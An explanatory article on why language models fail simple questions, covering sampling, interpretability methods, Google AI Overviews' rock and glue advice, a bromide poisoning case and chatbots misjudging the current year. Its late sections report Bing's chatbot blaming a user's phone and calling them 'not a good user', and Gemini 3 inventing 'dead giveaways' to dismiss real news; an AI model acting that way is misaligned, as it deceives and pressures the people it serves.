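# Errors that advanced language models make on simple tasks, and what they show about what the models can do

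## How a language model produces an answer, and four explanations of an error

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text a small piece at a time, estimating at each step which piece is likely to come next. By late 2026, the strongest models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they also made mistakes on some questions that most people answer easily.

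On 23 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s, and its rival OpenAI released another later that day. The conjecture is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

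On 24 November Google DeepMind launched a test of the opposite kind, Humanity's First Exam. It has 544 elementary questions, 316 with an image and 228 with text only, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on it, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and on average these five models answered every variant correctly on each of four attempts in 85.8% of the groups.

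If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster. The best models handle most groups without trouble but fail repeatedly on a few. Even on those, they seldom fail every time. When one success in four attempts was enough, the same five models scored 100%. This unevenness is often called "jagged intelligence", which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati glossed as "it works when it works" in *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM.

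### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone types "What is the capital of Australia?" The program first cuts the question into tokens, chunks of text that are often a word and sometimes part of one. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) says a model's vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token has an identifying number and an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model stores for it. Tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. From then on the model works only with the embeddings and not directly with spelling, which matters when someone asks about letters.

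The lists pass through a stack of a dozen to more than a hundred layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the lists of earlier tokens to the list of a later one, so that the list for "Australia" reflects that the question is about a capital. A second component then transforms each list on its own. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the end of the question to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

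Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 80%, Sydney 15% and Melbourne 5%, and each city is a single token (the figures are invented). A program that always took the most probable token would answer "Canberra" every time. It would also write dull, repetitive prose, so most systems sample instead, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. About one in five answers to this question would then name the wrong city. A setting called temperature, T, controls how widely the probability is spread across the tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5 Canberra's probability rises to 96%, and at T = 2 it falls to 59%.

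The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one, until it draws a token that marks the end. It does not go back to change earlier tokens, so if it draws "Sydney" first, the rest of the answer continues from "Sydney". A screenshot of one wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of how often a model gives that answer.

### Where the probabilities come from

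In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. At each position it assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. It does not depend on whether the text is true, so the model is trained to predict a mistake that many people have written down just as it is trained to predict a fact.

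Predicting the next token can amount to doing a task. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, used the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. Bhatia invented a language of 17 tokens (one per tile, one for the empty square and a full stop) and wrote each solution as a sentence, with sixteen tokens for the starting position followed by the tiles in the order they moved. A model that reliably predicts the next token of such sentences is choosing moves that solve the puzzle.

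Pretraining produces a model that continues text. If the model is given a question, it may well continue with more questions. In post-training, developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, and then on people's judgements of which of several responses is better. Barolo notes that because people tend to reward an agreeable assistant, this training also makes a model more likely to go along with a false premise.

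A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, had a cutoff of 30 September 2024, so it was ten months out of date at release. Developers compensate with retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval helps only if it fetches the right documents. A common method represents each passage as a list of numbers and looks for the passages closest to the question. Communications of the ACM points out that several passages can lie close together, with no guarantee that the method returns the right one.

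The fixed number of layers also limits how much computation a model can do for each new token, so a model that must answer in its first token or two has to fit the whole problem into that computation. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, which become part of the text it continues from. Developers train such models on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, where software can check the answers, and reinforce whatever led to correct ones. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning brought far smaller gains than on text and symbols.

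### Simple for whom?

A question counts as simple if most people find it easy, it takes one or two steps, and it has a clear right answer. Kelly and colleagues used similar criteria, requiring that a task be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and that a failure look absurd. They also kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so models presumably fail less often on easy questions in general than on the ones in their set.

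These criteria don't take into account what the model has to do. A person reads letters directly off the page and has often seen steam. A model receives a text question as tokens and relies on what people have written down, which rarely includes what everyone can see. Research mathematics has a large literature, and software can check many of its answers, so it is good material for training reasoning models. This probably explains part, but hardly all, of why a theorem can be easier for a model than a question about a row of mugs.

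A student who reliably solves equations at home may panic in an oral exam and get an easy one wrong. Cognitive scientists distinguish the student's competence, which is the underlying ability, from the student's performance, which is what the student produced on that occasion and under those conditions. In this case the student has the competence but performed poorly in the exam. The panic is an auxiliary factor, meaning that it lowers the mark but is not part of what the exam was meant to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky and gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her.

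Models have their own auxiliary factors, such as the prompt's format and length and the way the text divides into tokens. A model without post-training may give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one but be unable to reply in the form that a test requires. Comparisons with people can be unfair, because human participants often get instructions and practice trials and the models get neither. The distinction also applies to correct answers, which a model may have memorised. Philosophers disagree about how far the distinction carries over from people to models.

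### Four explanations of a wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a train that leaves at 9:40 will arrive. The journey takes 35 minutes, so the correct answer is 10:15, but the chatbot replies "10:05".

The first possibility is **missing information**, meaning that the model lacked a fact or was given a false one. Perhaps the journey took 25 minutes until the timetable changed after the training cutoff. The test is to put the current timetable into the prompt and see whether the answer changes to 10:15.

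If it does not, the cause may be a **missing ability**, meaning that the model cannot do what the task requires, which here is to add minutes past the hour. The error should then persist across repeated attempts, other wordings and other departure times, even with any help that does not give away the answer. This explanation is the hardest to establish because it means the model fails under all fair conditions, and a tester can try only some of them. A few successes that guessing cannot explain are enough to refute it.

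An **unused ability** is one that the model has but that does not determine the output. The same model might add times correctly for twenty other trains and still answer "10:05" for this one, because "9:40" and "10:05" often appeared together in its training text. A minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one small fact that changes the correct answer, can help test for this. If the departure moves to 9:50 and the reply is still "10:05", the departure time is not determining the answer. Together with the twenty correct sums, this suggests that the model can add times but did not use that ability here.

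Finally, the model may have done a **different task** from the one the user meant. For example, it may have answered 10:05, when the train stops at a suburban station, but the user wanted the time for the terminus. The reply is then correct for another reasonable reading of the question, and naming the station should correct the error.

Real cases are harder to classify because one change to a prompt can have two effects. Naming the station clarifies the task but also supplies a fact. Asking for written steps reminds the model to use an ability and also gives it more computation. An improvement can therefore mean that the model had the ability but did not use it, or that it can do the task only with computation spread over many tokens. Two explanations can also hold at once. Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail elementary questions because they lack the ability or because they use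 it inconsistently. The leading models score perfectly when one success in four attempts is enough, which favours the second answer for those models. However, when the answer is a small number of mugs, one of the four attempts could succeed by a lucky guess.

### Looking inside the model

A missing ability and an unused one produce the same wrong answer, so researchers often cannot tell them apart from a model's behaviour alone. They therefore also examine the numbers inside the model, which they can do after any layer. Each layer adds its result to the running state instead of overwriting it, which makes this easier. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as *h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁), where *h*ₗ is the state after layer *l* and *F*ₗ is that layer's computation.

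A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal state. To find out whether a model registers that a train arrives after the hour, a researcher would record that state on many such questions, train the probe to distinguish arrivals after the hour from other arrivals using only the recordings, and test it on new questions. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable, but the probe may have learnt to do the task itself. Charles Jin at MIT, who trained a model on programs that steer a simulated robot, checked for this by changing what the instructions meant. According to Communications of the ACM, the probe did not adapt to the new meanings, which suggests that it had been reading the robot's position from the model rather than computing it. A probe can also detect something correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe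 for grammatical category that actually detects which word is present, and gets the category right as a result.

The logit lens needs no extra training. It takes the state at a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own final step, which converts a state into token scores. For the question about Australia, "Sydney" might score highest halfway through the layers and "Canberra" near the end. In early layers, the lens often produces gibberish because the state is not yet in the format that the final step requires. The tuned lens refines this method by learning a translation for each layer.

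Neither method changes anything in the model. Ablation does: researchers switch off a component and observe whether the output changes. Activation patching copies part of the state from one run into another. In the example of van Duijn and colleagues, one prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and leads to "Paris", and the other is about the Colosseum and leads to "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's state with its state from the Eiffel Tower run, and measures how far the probability of "Paris" recovers:

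Effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean Eiffel Tower run, 0.1 in the corrupted Colosseum run and 0.7 after the swap, the swap restores 0.6 of the 0.8 difference, an effect of 0.75. Most of the difference between the two answers then passes through that component. A null result is harder to interpret, because models often hold the same information in several places and another component may compensate.

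These interventions matter because information can be present in a model without affecting what it writes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states that probes measure whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe on trials in which a model had picked the wrong item from about fifty candidates. In one setting, the probe recovered the right item 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

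A probe can find the correct answer inside a model that answered wrongly, but this does not show that the model "knew" the answer and failed to say it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample, shown here with invented numbers. A model always gives option A a score of 10, and gives option B a score of 5 when B is correct and 2 when it is not, so it always answers A. A probe on B's score would be right on every one of the model's errors, yet no information was lost on the way to the output. The scores contain the answer, but picking the highest score does not use it. A successful probe therefore does not locate the fault or show that the model could have acted on the information.

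Researchers have not settled how often models hold answers that they do not express. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed an open model, Pythia-6.9B, through its training and found that its internal states encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before its output reflected the difference. Another paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), has the reply "Mostly Not" in its title. However, a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, an internal representation steered the output although the logit lens, a tuned lens and a probe had all failed to decode the answer.

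Patching and ablation require access to a model's internal numbers, which the companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish. Most such work is therefore done on small open models and narrow tasks. Developers study their own systems, but van Duijn and colleagues observe that outsiders cannot easily replicate the results. When a commercial chatbot makes an error, its behaviour is often the only public evidence.

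## Advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza

On 14 May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews in its search engine in the United States. These are short answers that a language model writes, and they appear above the ordinary search results with links to web pages. About a week later, Quartz reported, users began sharing screenshots of strange and sometimes dangerous Overviews. One contained advice to eat a rock a day, and another contained advice to use glue to stop cheese sliding off pizza.

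Both suggestions came from jokes that people had published online. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, traces the advice to eat rocks to an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and the advice to use glue to a joking comment on the discussion site Reddit. A company that sells geology software had republished the Onion article on its own website, away from the newspaper's other jokes.

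Some of the other screenshots were fakes. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on 30 May in Google's blog post *AI Overviews* that people had shared a very large number of faked screenshots, and that Google had never shown the supposed Overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant or depression. In one viral screenshot, a supposed Overview suggested that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Reid encouraged readers to check such screenshots by running the search themselves. This is a weak test, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and Google was changing the system at the time. Reid's post did confirm that the rock and glue answers were real.

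### Google's explanation

In the post, Reid distinguished Overviews from chatbots. The model behind Overviews works with Google's ranking system, and Google built it to show only information "backed up by top web results". Google argued that Overviews therefore generally do not make things up, and that their errors usually happen because the system misread the query, misread a nuance of language on a web page, or had few good pages to draw on.

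The rock answer came from a "data void", a topic on which the web has little good material. Almost nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and hardly any page discussed the question seriously, so the joke was one of the few pages about it.

Reid attributed the advice to put glue on pizza to sarcastic posts on forums, which are often a good source of first-hand experience but sometimes contain bad advice. A data void does not explain this answer, because many people want to know how to keep cheese on a pizza and cookery sites have answers.

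Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, and limited the use of satire, humour, and forum posts where the posts could mislead. It also stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of query and tightened the rules for health. Reid added that Google had found content that broke its policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview. This figure excludes any answers that were wrong but not harmful or obscene enough to break a policy, so it is not an error rate.

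Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* criticized this explanation, pointing out that Google advertises Overviews for unusual questions, such as a request for a week of cheap microwave meals for a student in a dorm, and then blamed an unusual question for the failure. It also quoted Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, who objected that highly ranked pages are not necessarily accurate. Edwards's objection is more fundamental, because the rock answer met Google's own standard of being backed up by a top web result.

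### From the question to the answer

Google has not published the exact text that its model receives. Oumi, a company that later tested Overviews, called this the biggest difficulty in its testing method. But the general procedure is well known, and it is enough to explain how a sensible-looking system can recommend eating rocks.

When a user asks how many rocks to eat, the search system looks for pages that match the question. An article on that exact subject matches almost perfectly, whereas a medical page about digestion hardly matches. The software then places passages from the best matches in the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. The newspaper's name and the headlines around the article may be gone by this point, which would make the joke hard for a reader to spot. The model then computes the probability of each next token from everything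 in its input. Because the passage contains a direct answer to the question, the tokens of that answer become very likely, and the model presents the joke as advice.

The search system wrongly supplied satire as evidence. A person who ran the same search in 2023 could have found the same page and laughed at it, but the model restated the joke as plain advice, even though its training text presumably contained a great deal about what people eat. If Google told the model to stay close to its sources, however, the model did roughly what Google asked, and the mistake was asking for a summary of that page.

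Most of the fixes Reid listed keep unreliable pages away from the model or prevent an Overview from appearing. Reid didn't describe any of the fixes as making the model better at recognizing such pages.

### When a document contradicts what a model has learned

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested how models handle such conflicts. The test used 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a particular film. Before each question came one sentence that asserted a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

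How often the models followed the contradicting sentence depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. When the sentence came after the model's own earlier answer, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71% across five models. When the prompt told them to rely only on the document, they followed it almost every time.

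Many of these facts were obscure, and a model that doesn't know who directed a film has good reason to accept a document's answer. But four of the five models followed the sentence 94% to 99% of the time even on the most popular third of the subjects. Facts about those subjects are still much less familiar than the fact that people don't eat rocks, so the experiment probably overstates how easily a document makes a model ignore common sense.

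The results of earlier experiments had seemed to conflict. When Longpre and colleagues replaced names in existing passages in 2021, models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence, because a passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original name. A well-written satirical article has no such mismatch, since all its details support the joke.

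Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a situation closer to the rock case. They took 500 questions on which people commonly hold false beliefs, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. For each question, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the most common misconception as its only document, and the model answered 15% of the questions correctly. The researchers then had it give the answer that the document implies, give its own answer, compare the two, isolate the claim on which they conflict, and resolve the conflict. With these steps and the same documents, it answered 62% correctly.

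So for at least 47% of the questions, the model could produce the right answer but did not under the ordinary prompt. The five steps do give the model a hint that the document might be wrong. Chen and colleagues did not ask these 500 questions without a document, so we cannot tell from the 15% how many wrong answers the misconceptions caused.

Making a model more suspicious can lower its accuracy when documents are unaltered. In a larger test with 2,250 altered documents, the five steps raised Gemini's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%, but with the unaltered documents, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. A simpler instruction to override documents that conflict with established facts reached 73.5% on the altered ones, so telling the model to check produced much of the benefit.

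Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, give a mathematical reason why no fixed level of trust works. A program can run a model twice, once without the document and once with it, and combine the two sets of logits:

*z* = *z*₀ + *w*(*z*_d − *z*₀)

Here *z*₀ is the score without the document, *z*_d is the score with it, and *w* is the weight given to the document's effect. An ordinary system has *w* = 1. Some methods use a larger weight to make models follow their documents more closely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "none" scores 4 points higher than "one a day" without a document and 2 points lower with the Onion article. The combined score for "none" minus that for "one a day" is then 4 − 6*w*. At *w* = 1.5 the difference is −5, so the larger weight makes the mistake more likely. At *w* = 0.5 it is +1, and the model answers "none".

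Now suppose the scores are the same but the document is right, because it reports a change that happened after the training cutoff. A weight of 0.5 then keeps the outdated answer. AI products that get the date wrong face this risk, and their models should trust the document more. Jiang and colleagues therefore set the weight separately for each case, using signs of conflict between the two sets of scores.

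### Would the model have said it without the page?

A tester could check whether the search results caused the error by removing them and asking the same model the same question many times. If it answered that people should not eat rocks, the page caused the error, and the model had better information that it did not use. If it still recommended eating one rock a day, the joke had probably entered its training data, and it would be wrong to blame retrieval.

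Google's post reports no such comparison. Users could not run one either, because they could not get an Overview written without search results. Another Gemini model would be an imperfect substitute for the customised one in Search. The later experiments make it plausible that the page overrode what the model had learned, but they tested different models on different questions.

Sarkar argues that once the rock answer became famous, almost everyone who asked for it already knew not to eat rocks. They wanted something absurd to laugh at and share, and a sensible reply would have disappointed them. In Sarkar's view, the absurd answer was therefore correct for that purpose. Sarkar rejects the defence of "garbage in, garbage out", which blames the source material, because it still assumes that the user wanted the truth.

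This explains well why the question became popular, and it fits Google's remark that practically nobody had asked it before, but it doesn't explain well why the system produced the answer. The software did not treat people looking for a joke differently, and it would have given the same text to a child who asked in earnest. Sarkar accepts that an answer can mislead people if they lack the cultural background to recognise it as absurd, or if the error is subtle. Health advice often contains subtle errors.

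### The man who replaced salt with sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

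Bromide accumulates in the body and can cause psychiatric symptoms. The man became increasingly paranoid, had hallucinations and tried to leave the hospital, and doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

The doctors had no copy of the conversation, so they did not know how the man had phrased his question, what ChatGPT had written, or whether the reply contained a warning. They inferred from the timeline that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning".

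They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account credible, but it doesn't show what was said in his conversation. Bromide is a reasonable answer to their question if the question is about chemistry. If the man asked the same thing, the model may have answered a different question from the one he meant. If he wrote that he was going to eat the replacement, the reply was a far worse error.

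ChatGPT 3.5 normally answered without searching the web, so its answer in the bromide case probably didn't come from a retrieved page. Doctors documented the harm in detail, but the answer itself is lost. Screenshots preserve the answer about eating rocks, but there is little sign that anyone followed it. The two cases suggest that plausible advice can be more dangerous than absurd advice. Few people need to be told not to eat rocks, but sodium bromide looks like salt and has a similar name.

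When Live Science asked about the case in 2025 for *Diagnostic dilemma*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

### How accurate AI Overviews have become

Oumi tested Overviews for the New York Times with SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the Overviews contained the correct answer in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% did in early 2026, when Gemini 3 wrote them.

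The linked pages supported the correct answers less often over the same period. They failed to fully support 37% of correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. Oumi found that 39% of the Gemini 3 Overviews were both correct and fully supported. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that when Gemini models take a corrected version that Google prefers, they score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results. This answers the objection about errors but not the one about what people search for. Oumi also sells tools for building the kind of model it used to check the claims. Google has replaced Gemini 3 since the test.

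Health questions gave worse results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026 and received an Overview for 96.4%. GPT-4.1 scored the Overviews using a marking scheme that physicians had written for each question. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy, and 89% of the lost points were for missing content rather than false statements. On questions that called for emergency care, 94.9% of Overviews referred the user with appropriate urgency.

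For 2,065 questions, the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The more worrying result is that 22.2% of the Overviews for these questions contained at least one such claim. The questions come from a test for chatbots and are longer than typical searches, but the main results held up on the shorter questions.

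Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the text. After correcting for errors by their checking software, they estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements they could check had support. For instance, a parent who asked about a child's bumped head got advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. The correlation between support and answer quality was only 0.01, and Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest.

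This failure differs from the rock answer, which reproduced its source closely. The model may be answering these health questions mostly from its training rather than from the linked pages. Other possibilities are that the pages are outdated, or that the system writes the answer first and then looks for matching pages. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and noted that finding out would require comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval. That comparison is also missing for the rock answer.

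Diet advice has remained a problem. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that an Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty foods. Standard advice is the reverse, and specialists warned that following the Overview could make patients more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Google disputed the findings and said many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots. But it removed the Overviews for a few health queries, as EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* reported.

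In 2024 Google defended Overviews by citing tests in which they were about as accurate as featured snippets, the passages that it extracts from a single page and shows near the top of the results. That is not much reassurance on pregnancy and baby care. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) put 1,508 questions on these subjects to Google. When both features appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. Only 11% of the Overviews and 7% of the snippets contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

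### Which explanation fits

The best-supported explanation for the rock and glue advice is that the model lacked accurate information because the search system gave it false documents. Google confirmed that the rock answer came from a satirical page and attributed the glue answer to forum posts, and the wording of the advice matches the jokes in those sources.

The model probably had the ability to correct the mistake but did not use it. Later models often give the right answer when a prompt tells them to check a document or rely on their own knowledge, but follow the same false document when the prompt does not. Confirming that the 2024 model also had the knowledge would require testing it without the page. That model may also have lacked the ability to recognise satire once the usual clues were gone.

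The explanation that the model was doing a different task applies in part, because summarizing a page differs from advising someone on what to eat. It may apply more fully to the bromide case, but confirming that would require the conversation, which is lost.

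## Insisting on the wrong year

The model that recommended eating rocks relied on a false page. Chatbots have also rejected true evidence, including evidence of the current year. The two best-known cases involve Bing's chatbot in February 2023 and Gemini 3 in November 2025.

### Bing and the Avatar film

In February 2023, Microsoft began giving people on a waiting list access to a version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces a conversation that one user posted on Reddit. The user asked where *Avatar* was showing that day. The chatbot took this to mean the 2009 film, so the user named the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The chatbot replied that the sequel was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023.

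The user pointed out that 2022 could not be in the future if it was 2023. The chatbot agreed, but then wrote that it had meant 12 February 2022 and that the film was about ten months away. When the user replied that their phone also showed 2023, it suggested that the phone had a virus or the wrong settings. Eventually it wrote "You have not been a good user" and displayed a button for the user to admit being wrong.

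Willison considered whether the screenshots were fake and concluded that they were probably real, because they resembled other strange conversations with Bing and the poster's account looked genuine.

According to *Bing Unbound*, Microsoft said that long chat sessions confuse the model. The company limited users to five messages per session and soon raised the limit to six. Session length cannot explain the original error, since the model made the false claim about the film in reply to the second message. It may explain the hostility, because each argumentative reply became part of the text the model used to generate the next one.

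### Gemini 3 and Andrej Karpathy

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the model the date. It insisted that the year was 2024. BusinessGhana reported that when Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, the model replied that they were AI-generated fakes and described "dead giveaways" in the images that supposedly proved this.

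Karpathy then realised that the Google Search tool was off. With search on, the model looked up the headlines it had dismissed, including one about a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, and found they were true. It apologised and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." This was a single conversation, and Karpathy's own posts are the only source for it.

### Where a model gets the date

A model has no internal clock. It is a fixed set of numbers, so the same input gives the same token probabilities in 2026 as in 2024. The current date has to come from the prompt or a tool such as search. Without either, the model can only estimate the date from its training text. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists a training cutoff of January 2025, ten months before Karpathy's conversation.

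Training text can also lead a model to place the present earlier than its training cutoff. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training data contains relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each year followed the word "In" in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model whose data ran to the end of 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second.

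*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured where models' knowledge runs out, using 1,713 questions about events in the news since 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Anthropic gives the model's cutoff as January 2025, but its scores had already dropped for events almost two years before that.

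Models are also unreliable about their own cutoffs. Grok-4 knew about events until late 2024, matching the cutoff its developer, xAI, had declared, but it gave its cutoff as November 2023. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years earlier than the point where its measured knowledge dropped. September 2021 was the widely quoted cutoff of the original ChatGPT, so the model may have been repeating what people had written about its predecessor.

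### The year a model assumes

Van Adrichem and colleagues used two methods to measure what year a model assumes it is. They asked the model directly, and they also gave it fragments such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They took the model's current year to be the first year for which the present and future forms were more probable. Across 13 models without post-training, this year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It was too early for eight models and too late for one.

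A model's answer to "What year is it?" has a different origin and can simply reflect the dates in its training examples. Before post-training, OLMo 2's average answer was between 2011 and 2016, depending on the wording of the question. After post-training, it answered 2023 for every wording. Van Adrichem and colleagues then repeated the post-training with 200 added to every year in the examples, and the resulting model answered 2223.

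### How much the starting assumption matters

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 10% probability to the year being 2025. It then sees news articles that are ten times more likely to appear if it is 2025 than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9. That is a probability of about 53%, so the model should still be very unsure.

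If the model starts at 95% instead, the same articles raise the odds from 19:1 to 190:1, a probability of about 99.5%. The inference is correct in both cases, so if 10% was an unreasonable place to start, the error is in the starting assumption.

It was unreasonable for Gemini 3 to insist that the year was 2024. If some of its training text dated from January 2025, nobody could have used the finished model in 2024. Developers also spend months testing a model after its training cutoff, and people then use it for a year or more. A model that applied these facts to itself would assume, before seeing any evidence of the date, that its training text was probably many months old.

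The same arithmetic may explain why search worked when screenshots had failed. A user can easily forge a screenshot, but it is much harder to forge results that the model fetches through Google's own tool. If those results are 1,000 times more likely when it is 2025 than when it isn't, even a model that starts out 10% confident that it is 2025 should become 99% confident.

Nobody has shown that Gemini 3 performs a calculation like this, and a bad starting assumption does not justify everything it wrote. The "dead giveaways" were not evidence of forgery, so the model also invented support for its conclusion.

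### Why Bing contradicted itself

An old knowledge cutoff can explain Bing's first answer about the film. Several users extracted what appeared to be Microsoft's instructions to the chatbot, which said that its internal knowledge ended at some point in 2021 and that web searches would update it. Studios announce release dates well in advance, so the model could have taken the December 2022 date from its training text or from an old web page.

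But an old cutoff does not explain what happened after the chatbot had given the correct date. The conversation then contained everything needed to work out that the film was already in cinemas. The chatbot even agreed that 2022 is not in the future if the current year is 2023. It then resolved the conflict by changing the correct date and keeping the false claim about the film.

Gemini 2.5 contradicted itself in a similar way in April 2025. *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes its comments on a user's long document. The model gave the current date as 3 April 2025, but then placed January and March 2025 in the future. It objected that the document treated fires in January as a past event and cited pages from March.

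One possible reason is that a model can state one year while writing as if it were another. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model to use a prompt line beginning "The current year is", then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the given year only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

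They also found a difference between verb tense and stated year inside a larger OLMo 2 model. When they used activation patching to swap in the state for a different year, the verb tense changed to match that year. They found no equally consistent source for the year the model states. Bing's chatbot may have had the same split, since whether a film "is not yet released" or "was released" is a choice of tense.

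This is still a guess, because van Adrichem and colleagues studied small open models and did not discuss Bing. Their test is also demanding, since most of the 351 years are decades away from any year a user would need. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two largest models they tested, stated the right year every time, but its verb tenses matched that year 53% of the time.

### Treating the present as fiction

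A model can also explain away a date that it has read. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, another post on Google's forum, a user reported that the model wrote in its reasoning that dates in 2025 were "far in the future" and probably came from a fault in the user's system clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologised and then wrote that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

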